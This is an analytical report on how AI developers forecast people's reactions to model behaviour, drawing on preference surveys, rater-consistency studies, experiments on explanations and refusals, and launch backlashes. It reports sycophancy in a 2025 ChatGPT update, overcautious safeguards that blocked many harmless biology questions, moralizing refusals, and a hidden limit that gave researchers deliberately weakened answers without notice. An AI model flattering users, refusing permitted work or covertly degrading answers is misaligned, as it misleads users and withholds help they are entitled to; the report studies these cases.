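Raters follow a company's instructions, so their choices are weak evidence of whether the public would approve of its rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more direct test of its Model Spec, the published document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, and ranked four answers to each prompt. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

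Agreement was high on the parts of the Spec about honesty, expressing uncertainty, and fairness. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

This result shows how well the rules fit people's preferences, not how well OpenAI's staff could have predicted those preferences. Employees might have known that people would dislike a rule and kept it anyway. After the survey, OpenAI changed some parts of the Spec and left others alone, partly because of risks that participants wouldn't see in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company could have tested its staff's forecasts by asking them beforehand which parts of the Spec would be least popular.

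OpenAI also points out weaknesses in the 80% figure. It chose the prompts itself, and everyone in the survey could read English. The Spec leaves room for interpretation, and the model that applied it had been trained on data about human preferences, so it could have predicted what people would like even where the Spec gave little guidance.

*CoVal*, a follow-up project by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), gives some reason to take the last of these seriously. Participants in the survey had also rated how much they wanted an answer to meet various criteria, and could add their own. For a question about universal basic income, for example, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. Some criteria conflicted. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the answer should include relevant Islamic context, and another was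 that it should avoid religious commentary.

The researchers used about 15,000 such criteria, covering 986 prompts, to score the answers. For answers from the original survey, the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on only 58% to 61% of pairs. If the two measures are roughly comparable, a model applying OpenAI's rules matched people's choices better than people's own stated criteria did. The model's earlier training might explain this, which OpenAI could test by asking the same model to rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If it still agreed with people about 80% of the time, the original result would mainly be evidence about the model rather than the rules.

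Hitzig and colleagues also tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, and matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. A developer can therefore predict a group's average preference fairly well and still often be wrong about an individual user's.

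In an earlier project, from 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting "public constitution" shared roughly half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written, and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. This overlap is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 80%, because two very different sets of rules can still favour the same answer in most conversations.

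An average can also hide groups that a system suits badly. In *DiverValue-Bench* (2025), several language models' choices matched the preferences of users born in Portugal between 83% and 95% of the time, but matched those of users born in Brazil only between 6% and 28% of the time. The Brazilian percentages are multiples of one eighteenth, so they may rest on as few as 18 cases and can't describe Brazilians in general. They are still a reason to break down a figure like OpenAI's 80% by country before relying on it.

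### How consistent raters are with themselves

Some errors in predicting people's choices are unavoidable, because people don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were consistent 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

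These figures limit how accurate any forecast can be. Suppose each person leans toward one answer in every pair, and picks it with probability p on any given day. The chance that she makes the same choice twice is:

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so even a forecaster who knew which way everyone leaned would be wrong about 20% of the time. The limit on accuracy could also be lower. If people had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would also repeat themselves 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 / 2), but the best forecaster would be right only 68% of the time. These limits are rough because there were only ten participants.

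Disagreement among raters also limits how accurately anyone can predict the choice of a rater they know nothing about. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the best possible forecast of a random rater's choice would be right between 73% and 84% of the time. Reward models that were right 72.4% of the time may have had little room for improvement. A developer who correctly predicts 72% of raters' choices may likewise understand them about as well as anyone could.

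Developers can average out people's inconsistencies by asking more people only if those inconsistencies are random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often aren't, and that many ratings don't reflect a real preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can change the answers. In one dataset of chatbot ratings, the same person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

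In one dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. Some of the requests meant the same thing in different words. When one person rated both versions, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The inconsistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent raters did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority judgment on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. Asking more people of the same kind wouldn't remove a difference like this, because it is in one direction and so doesn't average out.

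The 18.6% may overstate the effect of inconsistency, because removing raters at random would also flip some verdicts on requests that divide raters almost evenly. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and harsh ratings. Raters in the study judged how harmful requests were rather than choosing between answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

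Still, the result means there may be no single public verdict for a developer to predict. A developer who correctly forecast every majority verdict in that dataset would be wrong about 18.6% of them if the inconsistent raters were removed. The form of the question can also matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites evidence that people's scores for answers imply different preferences from their rankings of them. A forecast about a contested request therefore needs to specify the wording of the question, the form of the judgment and whose judgments will count.

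## How people respond to the explanations developers give them

Developers who expect users to dislike a refusal, or to doubt a good recommendation, often add an explanation. They usually expect that people who see the system's reasons will understand it, trust it when it is right, and doubt it when it is wrong. This requires people to notice the explanation, understand it, use it to judge whether the answer is right, and act on that judgment. To take an invented figure, if 70% of users managed each step and the steps were independent, about a quarter would manage all four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). People who manage one step are probably more likely to manage the next, but an explanation can still fail even when no single step looks difficult.

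### What builders want and what they write

For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, almost all of whom worked on different AI products. Product teams often worried that users trusted the AI too little, and wanted to use explanations to increase adoption. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if users accept more of the AI's answers, even if many of the extra answers they accept are wrong.

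The designers also described users with more specific needs. Supply chain managers wanted to know why a tool predicted a late delivery, because they could do nothing about a storm but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Doctors disliked being given a system's explanation for a treatment, and wanted help with everything around the decision.

Before the interviews, Liao and colleagues listed the kinds of questions that existing explanation techniques could answer. The designers mentioned 170 questions from users, and 124 fitted the list. Another 24 didn't fit but applied to AI products in general, and the rest were too specific to one product to count. In principle, therefore, existing techniques could answer most of the questions users reportedly asked. But the questions came from designers, who could have been wrong about what users wanted.

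In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argue that most AI researchers build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. They borrow the idea from Alan Cooper, who blamed frustrating software on programmers designing for themselves.

An experiment in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) fits this argument. The researchers asked 194 graduate students, most of whom had worked or interned in data science or software, to explain an AI device that screens eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The explanations were meant for nurses and patients, but the researchers judged that about 88% of them required expertise in machine learning. Almost half of the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the photograph without saying what the highlights meant. One student printed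 a list of raw numbers for the top row of pixels. One of the better explanations told the patient the diagnosis, said that it could lead to blindness, and urged them to see a specialist.

Some students received one sentence of policy on explanations and others received a detailed list of requirements, but the difference in guidance had little effect. When the researchers graded students on following the list, more students included the required items, but their explanations were hardly any easier to understand. Only four of the explanations for patients met the required eighth-grade reading level.

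No nurses or patients read the explanations, so the 88% is itself a forecast of what they would understand. The researchers had interviewed clinicians and patients beforehand, which informed the forecast, but they acknowledge that they may judge more harshly than typical users would. The students also had no access to medical experts, whereas a company's team probably would.

### Noticing and understanding

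Some people ignore explanations even when they can explore them freely. In the experiment by Schuff and colleagues, some participants could type in any sentence and see how the program labelled its sentiment, but 21% of them never did.

Chatbot users often can't see the full explanation. Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of these steps rather than the steps themselves. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports a survey of nine people chosen for their experience with such models, eight of whom said they reviewed the reasoning sometimes or often. Typical users probably look less often.

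People who read an accurate explanation may still not understand the system. Schuff and colleagues tested explanations of a program that added up a score for each word. The explanations showed how large each score was, but they did not improve people's predictions of what the program would do. Showing the scores as coloured highlights made the program feel more predictable than showing them as a bar chart. Across all participants, how predictable the program felt had a correlation of only 0.05 with how well people predicted it, though a more flexible analysis found a modest link. People who trusted the program more tended to predict it less well.

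Training in AI changes how people read explanations, sometimes for the worse. In an experiment, 96 students on an AI course and 53 people who knew nothing about AI watched three simulated robots make identical movements. One robot gave reasons in plain English, another announced each move, and the third displayed a list of numbers. The numbers came from the procedure that chose the robot's moves, but without labels they meant almost nothing to anyone watching. Both groups still placed too much trust in the numbers, and the AI students did so more than the others.

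Professionals can make similar mistakes. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier findings that machine learning practitioners misused tools for explaining a model's predictions and relied on them too heavily. Developers are therefore a risky test audience for explanations. They know too much about the system to stand in for newcomers, and they may see meaning in an explanation that contains little.

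### Judging an answer and acting on it

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI's advice. They recruited 1,626 people online to do one of three tasks: judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, do the same for book reviews, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. In most versions of each task, an AI recommended an answer and stated its confidence, and in some it also gave an explanation. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the answer to a logic question. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people would gain little by accepting every recommendation.

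People judged 82% of beer reviews correctly on their own, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations didn't improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation on beer reviews and logic questions, whether it was right or wrong.

A little arithmetic shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose people choose between two options, and the AI recommends the right one in a share *a* of cases. If an explanation raises acceptance of right recommendations by R percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by W, accuracy changes by:

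a × R − (1 − a) × W

The AI was right about 84% of the beer reviews. If people already accept nearly all of its right recommendations, an explanation can't raise that acceptance rate much. If an explanation hypothetically raised acceptance of right recommendations by 2 percentage points and of wrong ones by 10, accuracy would change by only 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 ≈ 0.1 points. The overall score wouldn't show that people had become much easier to mislead.

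Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. Of those who saw explanations, 42% said they had used them. Only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, and 9% mentioned using them to read faster.

For beer reviews, 53% of people found explanations useful when a human expert had chosen the highlighted text, compared with 38% when software had chosen it. But their decisions were no more accurate with the expert's version. A team that chose between the two versions by asking users would have picked the expert's, and paid for the expert, without improving users' decisions.

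People can also doubt an answer at the right time and still make the wrong decision. In one version of the experiment, people saw evidence for both leading answers when the AI was unsure. They then agreed with the AI less often, as the researchers had hoped, but their accuracy didn't measurably improve. Doubting the AI only helps people if they can work out which recommendations to reject and what the right answer is.

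### One study with several winners

Bansal and colleagues used text classifiers that are now old, and software or experts produced the explanations separately. Current language models write fluent explanations of their own answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested several kinds of explanation on hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who knew some of the subject matter but could rarely solve the problems. Each judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were right, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Four of the answers were wrong.

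About 25 people saw each of five formats. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
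| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

The best format depends on the measure. People were most satisfied with the one-sided argument as an account of how the AI had reached its answer, but a different model had written it afterwards, so they couldn't have learned much from it about R1's actual reasoning. People who saw the full reasoning were the least satisfied but accepted right answers most often, by only one point over those who saw the one-sided argument. People who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often. None of these columns measures whether people understood the model well enough to predict its answers to new problems.

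In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both. These results don't quite support their conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. All four formats also reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong, from 47% to between 41% and 44%, although Palod and colleagues say that only the for-and-against format did.

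The study was also small, with only about 100 judgments of wrong answers per format, so the 7-point difference between the for-and-against format and the answer alone could easily be due to chance. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers is somewhat stronger evidence.

A developer would also need to know how often the system is wrong. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Out of 100 answers, people who see the full reasoning would reject about 22.5 right ones and accept 5.4 wrong ones, for a total of 28 mistakes. With arguments for and against, they would reject 29 right answers and accept 4.7 wrong ones, or 34 mistakes in all. Someone who accepted everything would make only 10. Arguments for and against would still be the better of the two formats if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much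 harm as rejecting a right one. (People would probably trust a more accurate system more, so real totals would differ.)

Users' ratings of individual explanations could mislead a developer even further. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). Most of the answers behind the unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so people may have taken confusing reasoning as a warning. A developer who tidied up the reasoning to get better ratings might remove that warning.

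### Displayed reasoning, confidence and sources

Other recent studies of language models mostly support the older finding that explanations persuade people more than they help them judge. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and people who agreed with it or trusted it more found fewer of the errors. Agreeing may have made people read less carefully, or those who missed an error may have had no reason to disagree.

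*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the company Okoone, describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which evaluators decided whether proposals should pass. Seeing a language model's recommendation brought their decisions closer to those of four human experts, but not when the recommendation came with a written rationale.

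Sources seem to affect people differently from explanations. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarized by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions. Showing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies in what the model wrote. The difference between sources and explanations makes sense if people can check a source, while an explanation only gives them more of the model's own words. But a source can only help this way if it exists and people look at it, so a developer shouldn't expect the same benefit from a model that invents citations.

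The evidence on stated confidence is more mixed. Some participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment made up a simple rule, such as following the AI only when its confidence was above 85%. Such a rule works if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, which the researchers had ensured for the reviews. But language models are often overconfident when they state their confidence in words, especially on specialized subjects, according to research by Xiong and colleagues cited by Palod's team. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people also overestimate language models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations.

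People can't identify wrong answers from confidence figures alone, even when the figures are accurate. If a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident in each of ten answers, about two will be wrong, but all ten have the same figure. A person who has no other way to tell them apart does best to accept all ten. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to an AI's accuracy without improving their decisions.

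### When explanations help

On average, explanations seem to do little to improve the decisions people make with AI. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* quotes a meta-analysis of more than 300 results that found no significant effect. But explanations could still help with some tasks and do harm in others, with the effects averaging out to near zero.

Explanations can help when the AI is much more accurate than the person. In one earlier study that Bansal and colleagues discuss, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and about 75% with an AI that explained its recommendations. The AI alone was right 87% of the time. Suppose an explanation persuades people to accept 10 percentage points more of both the correct and the incorrect recommendations from such an AI. By the formula above, accuracy rises by 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 10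 = 7.4 points, although people are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Letting the AI decide alone would still be better, unless the law or ethics requires a human decision.

Explanations can also help people who know enough to spot errors in them. Book reviews were an exception to the general pattern in Bansal's experiment, with explanations of the AI's recommendation improving people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Bansal and colleagues also cite a medical example in which doctors examined a model whose overall workings were visible. The doctors found that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death from pneumonia, and they knew enough about asthma to recognize this pattern as spurious.

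The same explanation can help some users and distract others. In the exam experiment, people who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged 64% of answers correctly when they saw arguments for and against, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. People who said they already knew the solution did worse with the arguments, judging 62% of answers correctly compared with 80% when they saw only the answer. These subgroups were small, but the difference is plausible because someone who already knows the answer has nothing to gain from a well-written argument against it.

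Helping people make more accurate decisions is also only one reason to explain a system. People may want to know whether a company used AI, what data it used, or how to challenge the result. According to Nahar, Omar and colleagues, end users tend to say they don't want detailed technical explanations and care more about facts like these, including whether an independent party has audited the system. An explanation that gives people this information could be worthwhile even if it doesn't change how often they accept the AI's answers.

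How useful an explanation is also depends on what the user is trying to do. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, give the example of an AI that estimates house prices. A seller might look for reasons to ask for more money, while an estate agent might want to know why the AI's estimate differs from her own. The researchers asked 32 lay people to help design explanations for four kinds of decision, using cards that showed formats such as similar examples and simple rules. This kind of exercise can reveal what people want to use an explanation for, but their preferences wouldn't show which format leads to better decisions.

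To predict whether an explanation will improve decisions, a developer needs to know how often the AI is wrong, whether users can recognize its mistakes, and how much harm each kind of error does. Knowing that users like the explanation is a poor substitute for any of these. If a health chatbot wrongly describes two medicines as safe together and explains why, a nurse may spot the mistake in the reasoning, while a patient may become more confident in the wrong answer.

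## How users reacted to new model behaviour and safety features

A company can try out an explanation or a refusal on a few hundred people, but it learns how users in general react only after release. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly discussed several changes that angered their users, and in some cases they said what they had expected, though mostly after users had reacted. Anger alone doesn't prove that a forecast failed, because a company may release a feature knowing that people will dislike it.

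### Misjudging one's own chatbot

Some forecasts fail because the developer misjudges the chatbot rather than its users. In the experiment by Karny and colleagues, 80 people wrote instructions for emotional-support chatbots and misjudged 11 of 15 traits, mostly in the chatbots' favour. They expected the chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the researchers' measure indicated, and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests).

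The count of 11 overstates how many errors people made. People gave only eight ratings, each on a scale between two opposites such as sycophantic and honest, so anyone who expected too much honesty also tended to expect too little sycophancy. Six of the eight scales had a good end and a bad end, and people erred in the chatbot's favour on four of those six. Their errors on the other two were small. Karny and colleagues also warn that the coarse scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than people intended.

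People were better at judging which chatbots would show more of a trait. Their predictions rose with the measured scores for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. Similarly, the online workers in the key-pressing study ranked the instructions well but misjudged the scores.

Despite these errors, people rated their success in creating the personality they wanted at about 6 out of 7 after chatting with their chatbots for ten minutes. A designer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to suspect that the chatbots were more sycophantic than predicted.

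### An update that users liked at first

OpenAI had far better tools than these participants, but it also failed to predict how sycophantic its April 2025 update to ChatGPT would be. It later withdrew the update, which combined several changes to the GPT-4o model, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they made the model flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it.

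Before releasing the update, OpenAI had conflicting evidence about how people would react. Its automated tests generally looked good, as did the A/B test with a small number of users, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update on April 24 and 25. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. By April 27, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

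The A/B test seems to have predicted users' first reactions correctly, but not the later judgment that a chatbot shouldn't behave this way. That error was hard to catch because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings as one of its measures in the test. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to score well on that measure.

It is less clear whether individual users changed their minds. OpenAI does not say how many people complained, so the users who liked the model in the test may still have liked it while other people objected. The company also had its own reason to withdraw the update, because its Model Spec discourages sycophancy even when users enjoy it.

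The expert testers' phrase "slightly off" is too vague to score as a forecast, even though their doubts look impressive in hindsight. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI also hasn't published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that went well. If they had doubts about every update, their warning about this one would be little evidence of foresight.

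OpenAI had also paid too little attention to what people used ChatGPT for. It wrote afterwards that many people had started to ask for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier and hadn't been a main focus of its safety work. Praising someone's plan to walk out of a marriage in anger could do much more harm than overpraising their poem. A forecast based on typical requests can therefore be wrong about the conversations where a bad response would do the most harm, even if it is right about most others.

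### Taking away a familiar model

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and immediately removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. The company had assumed that almost everyone would be happy to get a better model, according to *My dinner with Altman*, Platformer's account of a dinner where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to reporters. The removal instead caused the largest user backlash in the company's history.

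Some users had built their work around the older models, and others had become emotionally attached to them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, analysed 150 social media and video-site posts from the first two days, in which people often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or even a boyfriend. Japanese posts mostly expressed loss, while English ones contained more anger and jokes. These posts can help explain why people were upset, but they can't be used to estimate how many people felt that way.

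A day after the launch, Altman wrote in a post that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways (*Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash*). Two days later he promised to bring GPT-4o back. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath that the strength of people's attachment had surprised him (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

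With GPT-5, OpenAI mainly misjudged people rather than the model. It may well have been right that GPT-5 was more capable, and Altman told reporters that revenue from businesses and programmers who build on OpenAI's models had roughly doubled within 48 hours. But people won't necessarily choose a more capable model over one they already like.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI overlooked. According to Platformer, the company hadn't considered that some users had formed relationships with its models. But Futurism's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up* quotes Altman as saying that the company knew about those users. He contrasted them with hundreds of millions of others who had no such relationship but had got used to ChatGPT's supportive manner. If he is right, OpenAI had thought about the most attached users but underestimated how much everyone else would notice the change.

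Altman and Turley may have failed to predict the backlash partly because they assumed that users shared their tastes. Altman said he hadn't felt "an ounce" of grief over GPT-4o. Turley said he liked GPT-5's brevity but that many people didn't, according to *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5*. Both men spoke after the backlash, so their remarks show that their tastes differed from those of the people who complained, but not that they had relied on their own tastes to predict the reaction.

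The assumption that almost everyone would welcome GPT-5 could have been nearly true. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If 99% of them had been happy with the change, 7 million would still have been unhappy, more than enough to fill Reddit with complaints. A company of this size needs to predict both what most people will prefer and how strongly a small minority will feel.

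OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, and said that some users would find the loss frustrating. It had made newer models warmer and let users adjust the models' tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure may understate how many people would miss GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If the figure refers to all users and one user in 20 was a subscriber (an invented number), then 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o were doing so every day. The people who selected an old model each day were probably also the ones who cared about it most.

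OpenAI correctly predicted frustration, but it didn't estimate how many people would be frustrated or for how long. 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that in October supporters were still asking Altman to bring GPT-4o back. One had proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model so that people could run it themselves. Users also became attached to a later model. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, describes similar complaints in November about the retirement of GPT-5.6, whose fans considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

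### How people take a refusal

Refusals are easier to study than attachment, because researchers can show randomly chosen people different versions of the same reply. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the AI declined to answer either 2 or 4 of 18 questions, and people liked refusals even less than false answers. Some people saw only that the AI was unable to answer. Others also read that it had found too little information or that its information conflicted, which is the reason the health team's chatbot would give.

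| Questions declined | Satisfaction without a reason (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with a reason (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The small gain from giving a reason when refusals were frequent could be due to chance. Even the best-liked refusals scored below 2 on a five-point scale.

The refusals didn't make people like the other answers any less, which makes their overall effect easy to predict. People who saw no refusals gave an average rating of 3.38. If two of the 18 answers are replaced by refusals that people rate at 1.91, the average should be:

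(16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 ≈ 3.22

The measured average was 3.21. In this experiment, a developer who knew how often the system refused and how much people disliked each refusal could have predicted overall satisfaction almost exactly.

Reactions varied between users. People with a strong need for definite answers gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so the users who most dislike refusals may be among those most easily misled by false answers.

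The wording of a refusal can matter more than the user's reason for asking. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people eight exchanges each and told them to imagine an innocent or a harmful motive for each request. For example, someone might want classic jokes to include in a light-hearted book, or to rework so they offend people. The chatbot answered fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered a safer topic, or gave a "partial" answer that sounded cooperative but left out the specifics.

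People liked full answers best, whatever their motive. Partial answers came next and lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals with a reason and offers of a safer topic ranked between partial answers and flat refusals. The participants were Americans acting out a motive in single exchanges, so the results may not hold for people with real needs or for long conversations.

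Reward models would have predicted these reactions poorly. Zheng and colleagues used five reward models and a language model judge to score the same kinds of reply. These systems often scored the partial answer lowest of all the alternatives to a full answer, although people liked it best. Several gave flat refusals their highest scores when the user's motive was harmful. A developer who used these scores to choose the wording of refusals could have picked the version that users like least.

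The chatbots in that study are now old, but more recent ones don't seem to refuse more gently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines how models, including Claude Opus 4.6, word their refusals of mostly harmful requests. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. They seldom included an apology or other softening, and typically criticized the request. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research by Pasch in which users rated answers much lower when the model refused on ethical grounds. A user planning a crime may deserve the criticism, but a novelist asking about poison for a book would probably find it insulting.

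Developers can also edit a harmful answer instead of having the model refuse. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested a model that rewrites answers to remove harmful content. Before the experiment, seven researchers, executives and programmers imagined what users, developers and project leaders would care about. They listed fairness, relevance, keeping the original meaning, removing the harm and usefulness to a business. The 57 participants cared about the original meaning, but they also gave answers lower ratings for small grammatical errors, which weren't on the team's list. Ratings also depended on whether participants had worked with AI, which is another reason for developers not to treat their own reaction to a safety feature as typical.

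Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues rated partial answers straight after reading them, so the experiment didn't test how they would feel if they later learned that the chatbot had held something back. This is an important risk because a partial answer is deliberately vague and never mentions that anything is missing.

### An open limit and a hidden one

Users may object to a safety feature that they only discover by accident. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that temporarily switched ChatGPT to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. After strong reactions from users, Turley said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the model it was using if people asked. A month earlier, Altman had said that ChatGPT would start to display which model it was using, so users had some reason to expect a notice. OpenAI didn't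 say what reaction it had expected, so we can't tell whether it failed to predict this one.

Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with two kinds of limits, only one of which users could see.

| | Biology | Building advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the user saw | A notice that a less capable model would answer | A weaker answer, with no notice |
| Requests affected at launch | Almost all biology requests | About 0.03% of all requests, by Anthropic's estimate |
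| What Anthropic changed | In August, it cut the number of affected requests by about 85% | Within about a day, it promised to make the limit visible |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew the biology limit would frustrate people with legitimate questions. Anthropic kept the limit because it feared that someone could use the model to develop a biological weapon, and because making the limit more precise would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This account dates from August, but Anthropic made part of this forecast publicly on launch day, when its employee Dianne Na Penn acknowledged that the model would at first block some harmless requests (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The complaints about biology therefore don't show that Anthropic misjudged its users.

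In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. If the new version still caught every request it was meant to catch, at least that share of the earlier cases were false positives, meaning harmless requests that the safeguard had treated as risky. They included everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

The hidden limit affected far fewer people but caused an uproar within hours. Anthropic had disclosed it in the model's system card, a developer's document describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards. But the card was 319 pages long, and users could not tell when the limit applied to their own requests. A researcher could receive a deliberately weakened answer that looked like the best the model could produce.

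*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes longer, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Hiding the safeguard had kept the number of affected requests low, but Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It also warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined its safeguards.

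Multiplying how often refusals occur by how much each one annoys people worked for visible refusals, but it doesn't work when a limit is hidden. One reason is that an average over all requests can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If the affected requests, 0.03% of the total, all came from 1% of Claude's traffic, the limit would apply to 3% of the requests in that group.

Hiding the limit also casts doubt on answers that it didn't affect. Suppose a researcher in that group knows that Claude makes an ordinary mistake in 5% of its answers, and that a hidden limit spoils another 3% of her requests. When she gets a bad answer, the chance that it was deliberate is:

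0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 0.38

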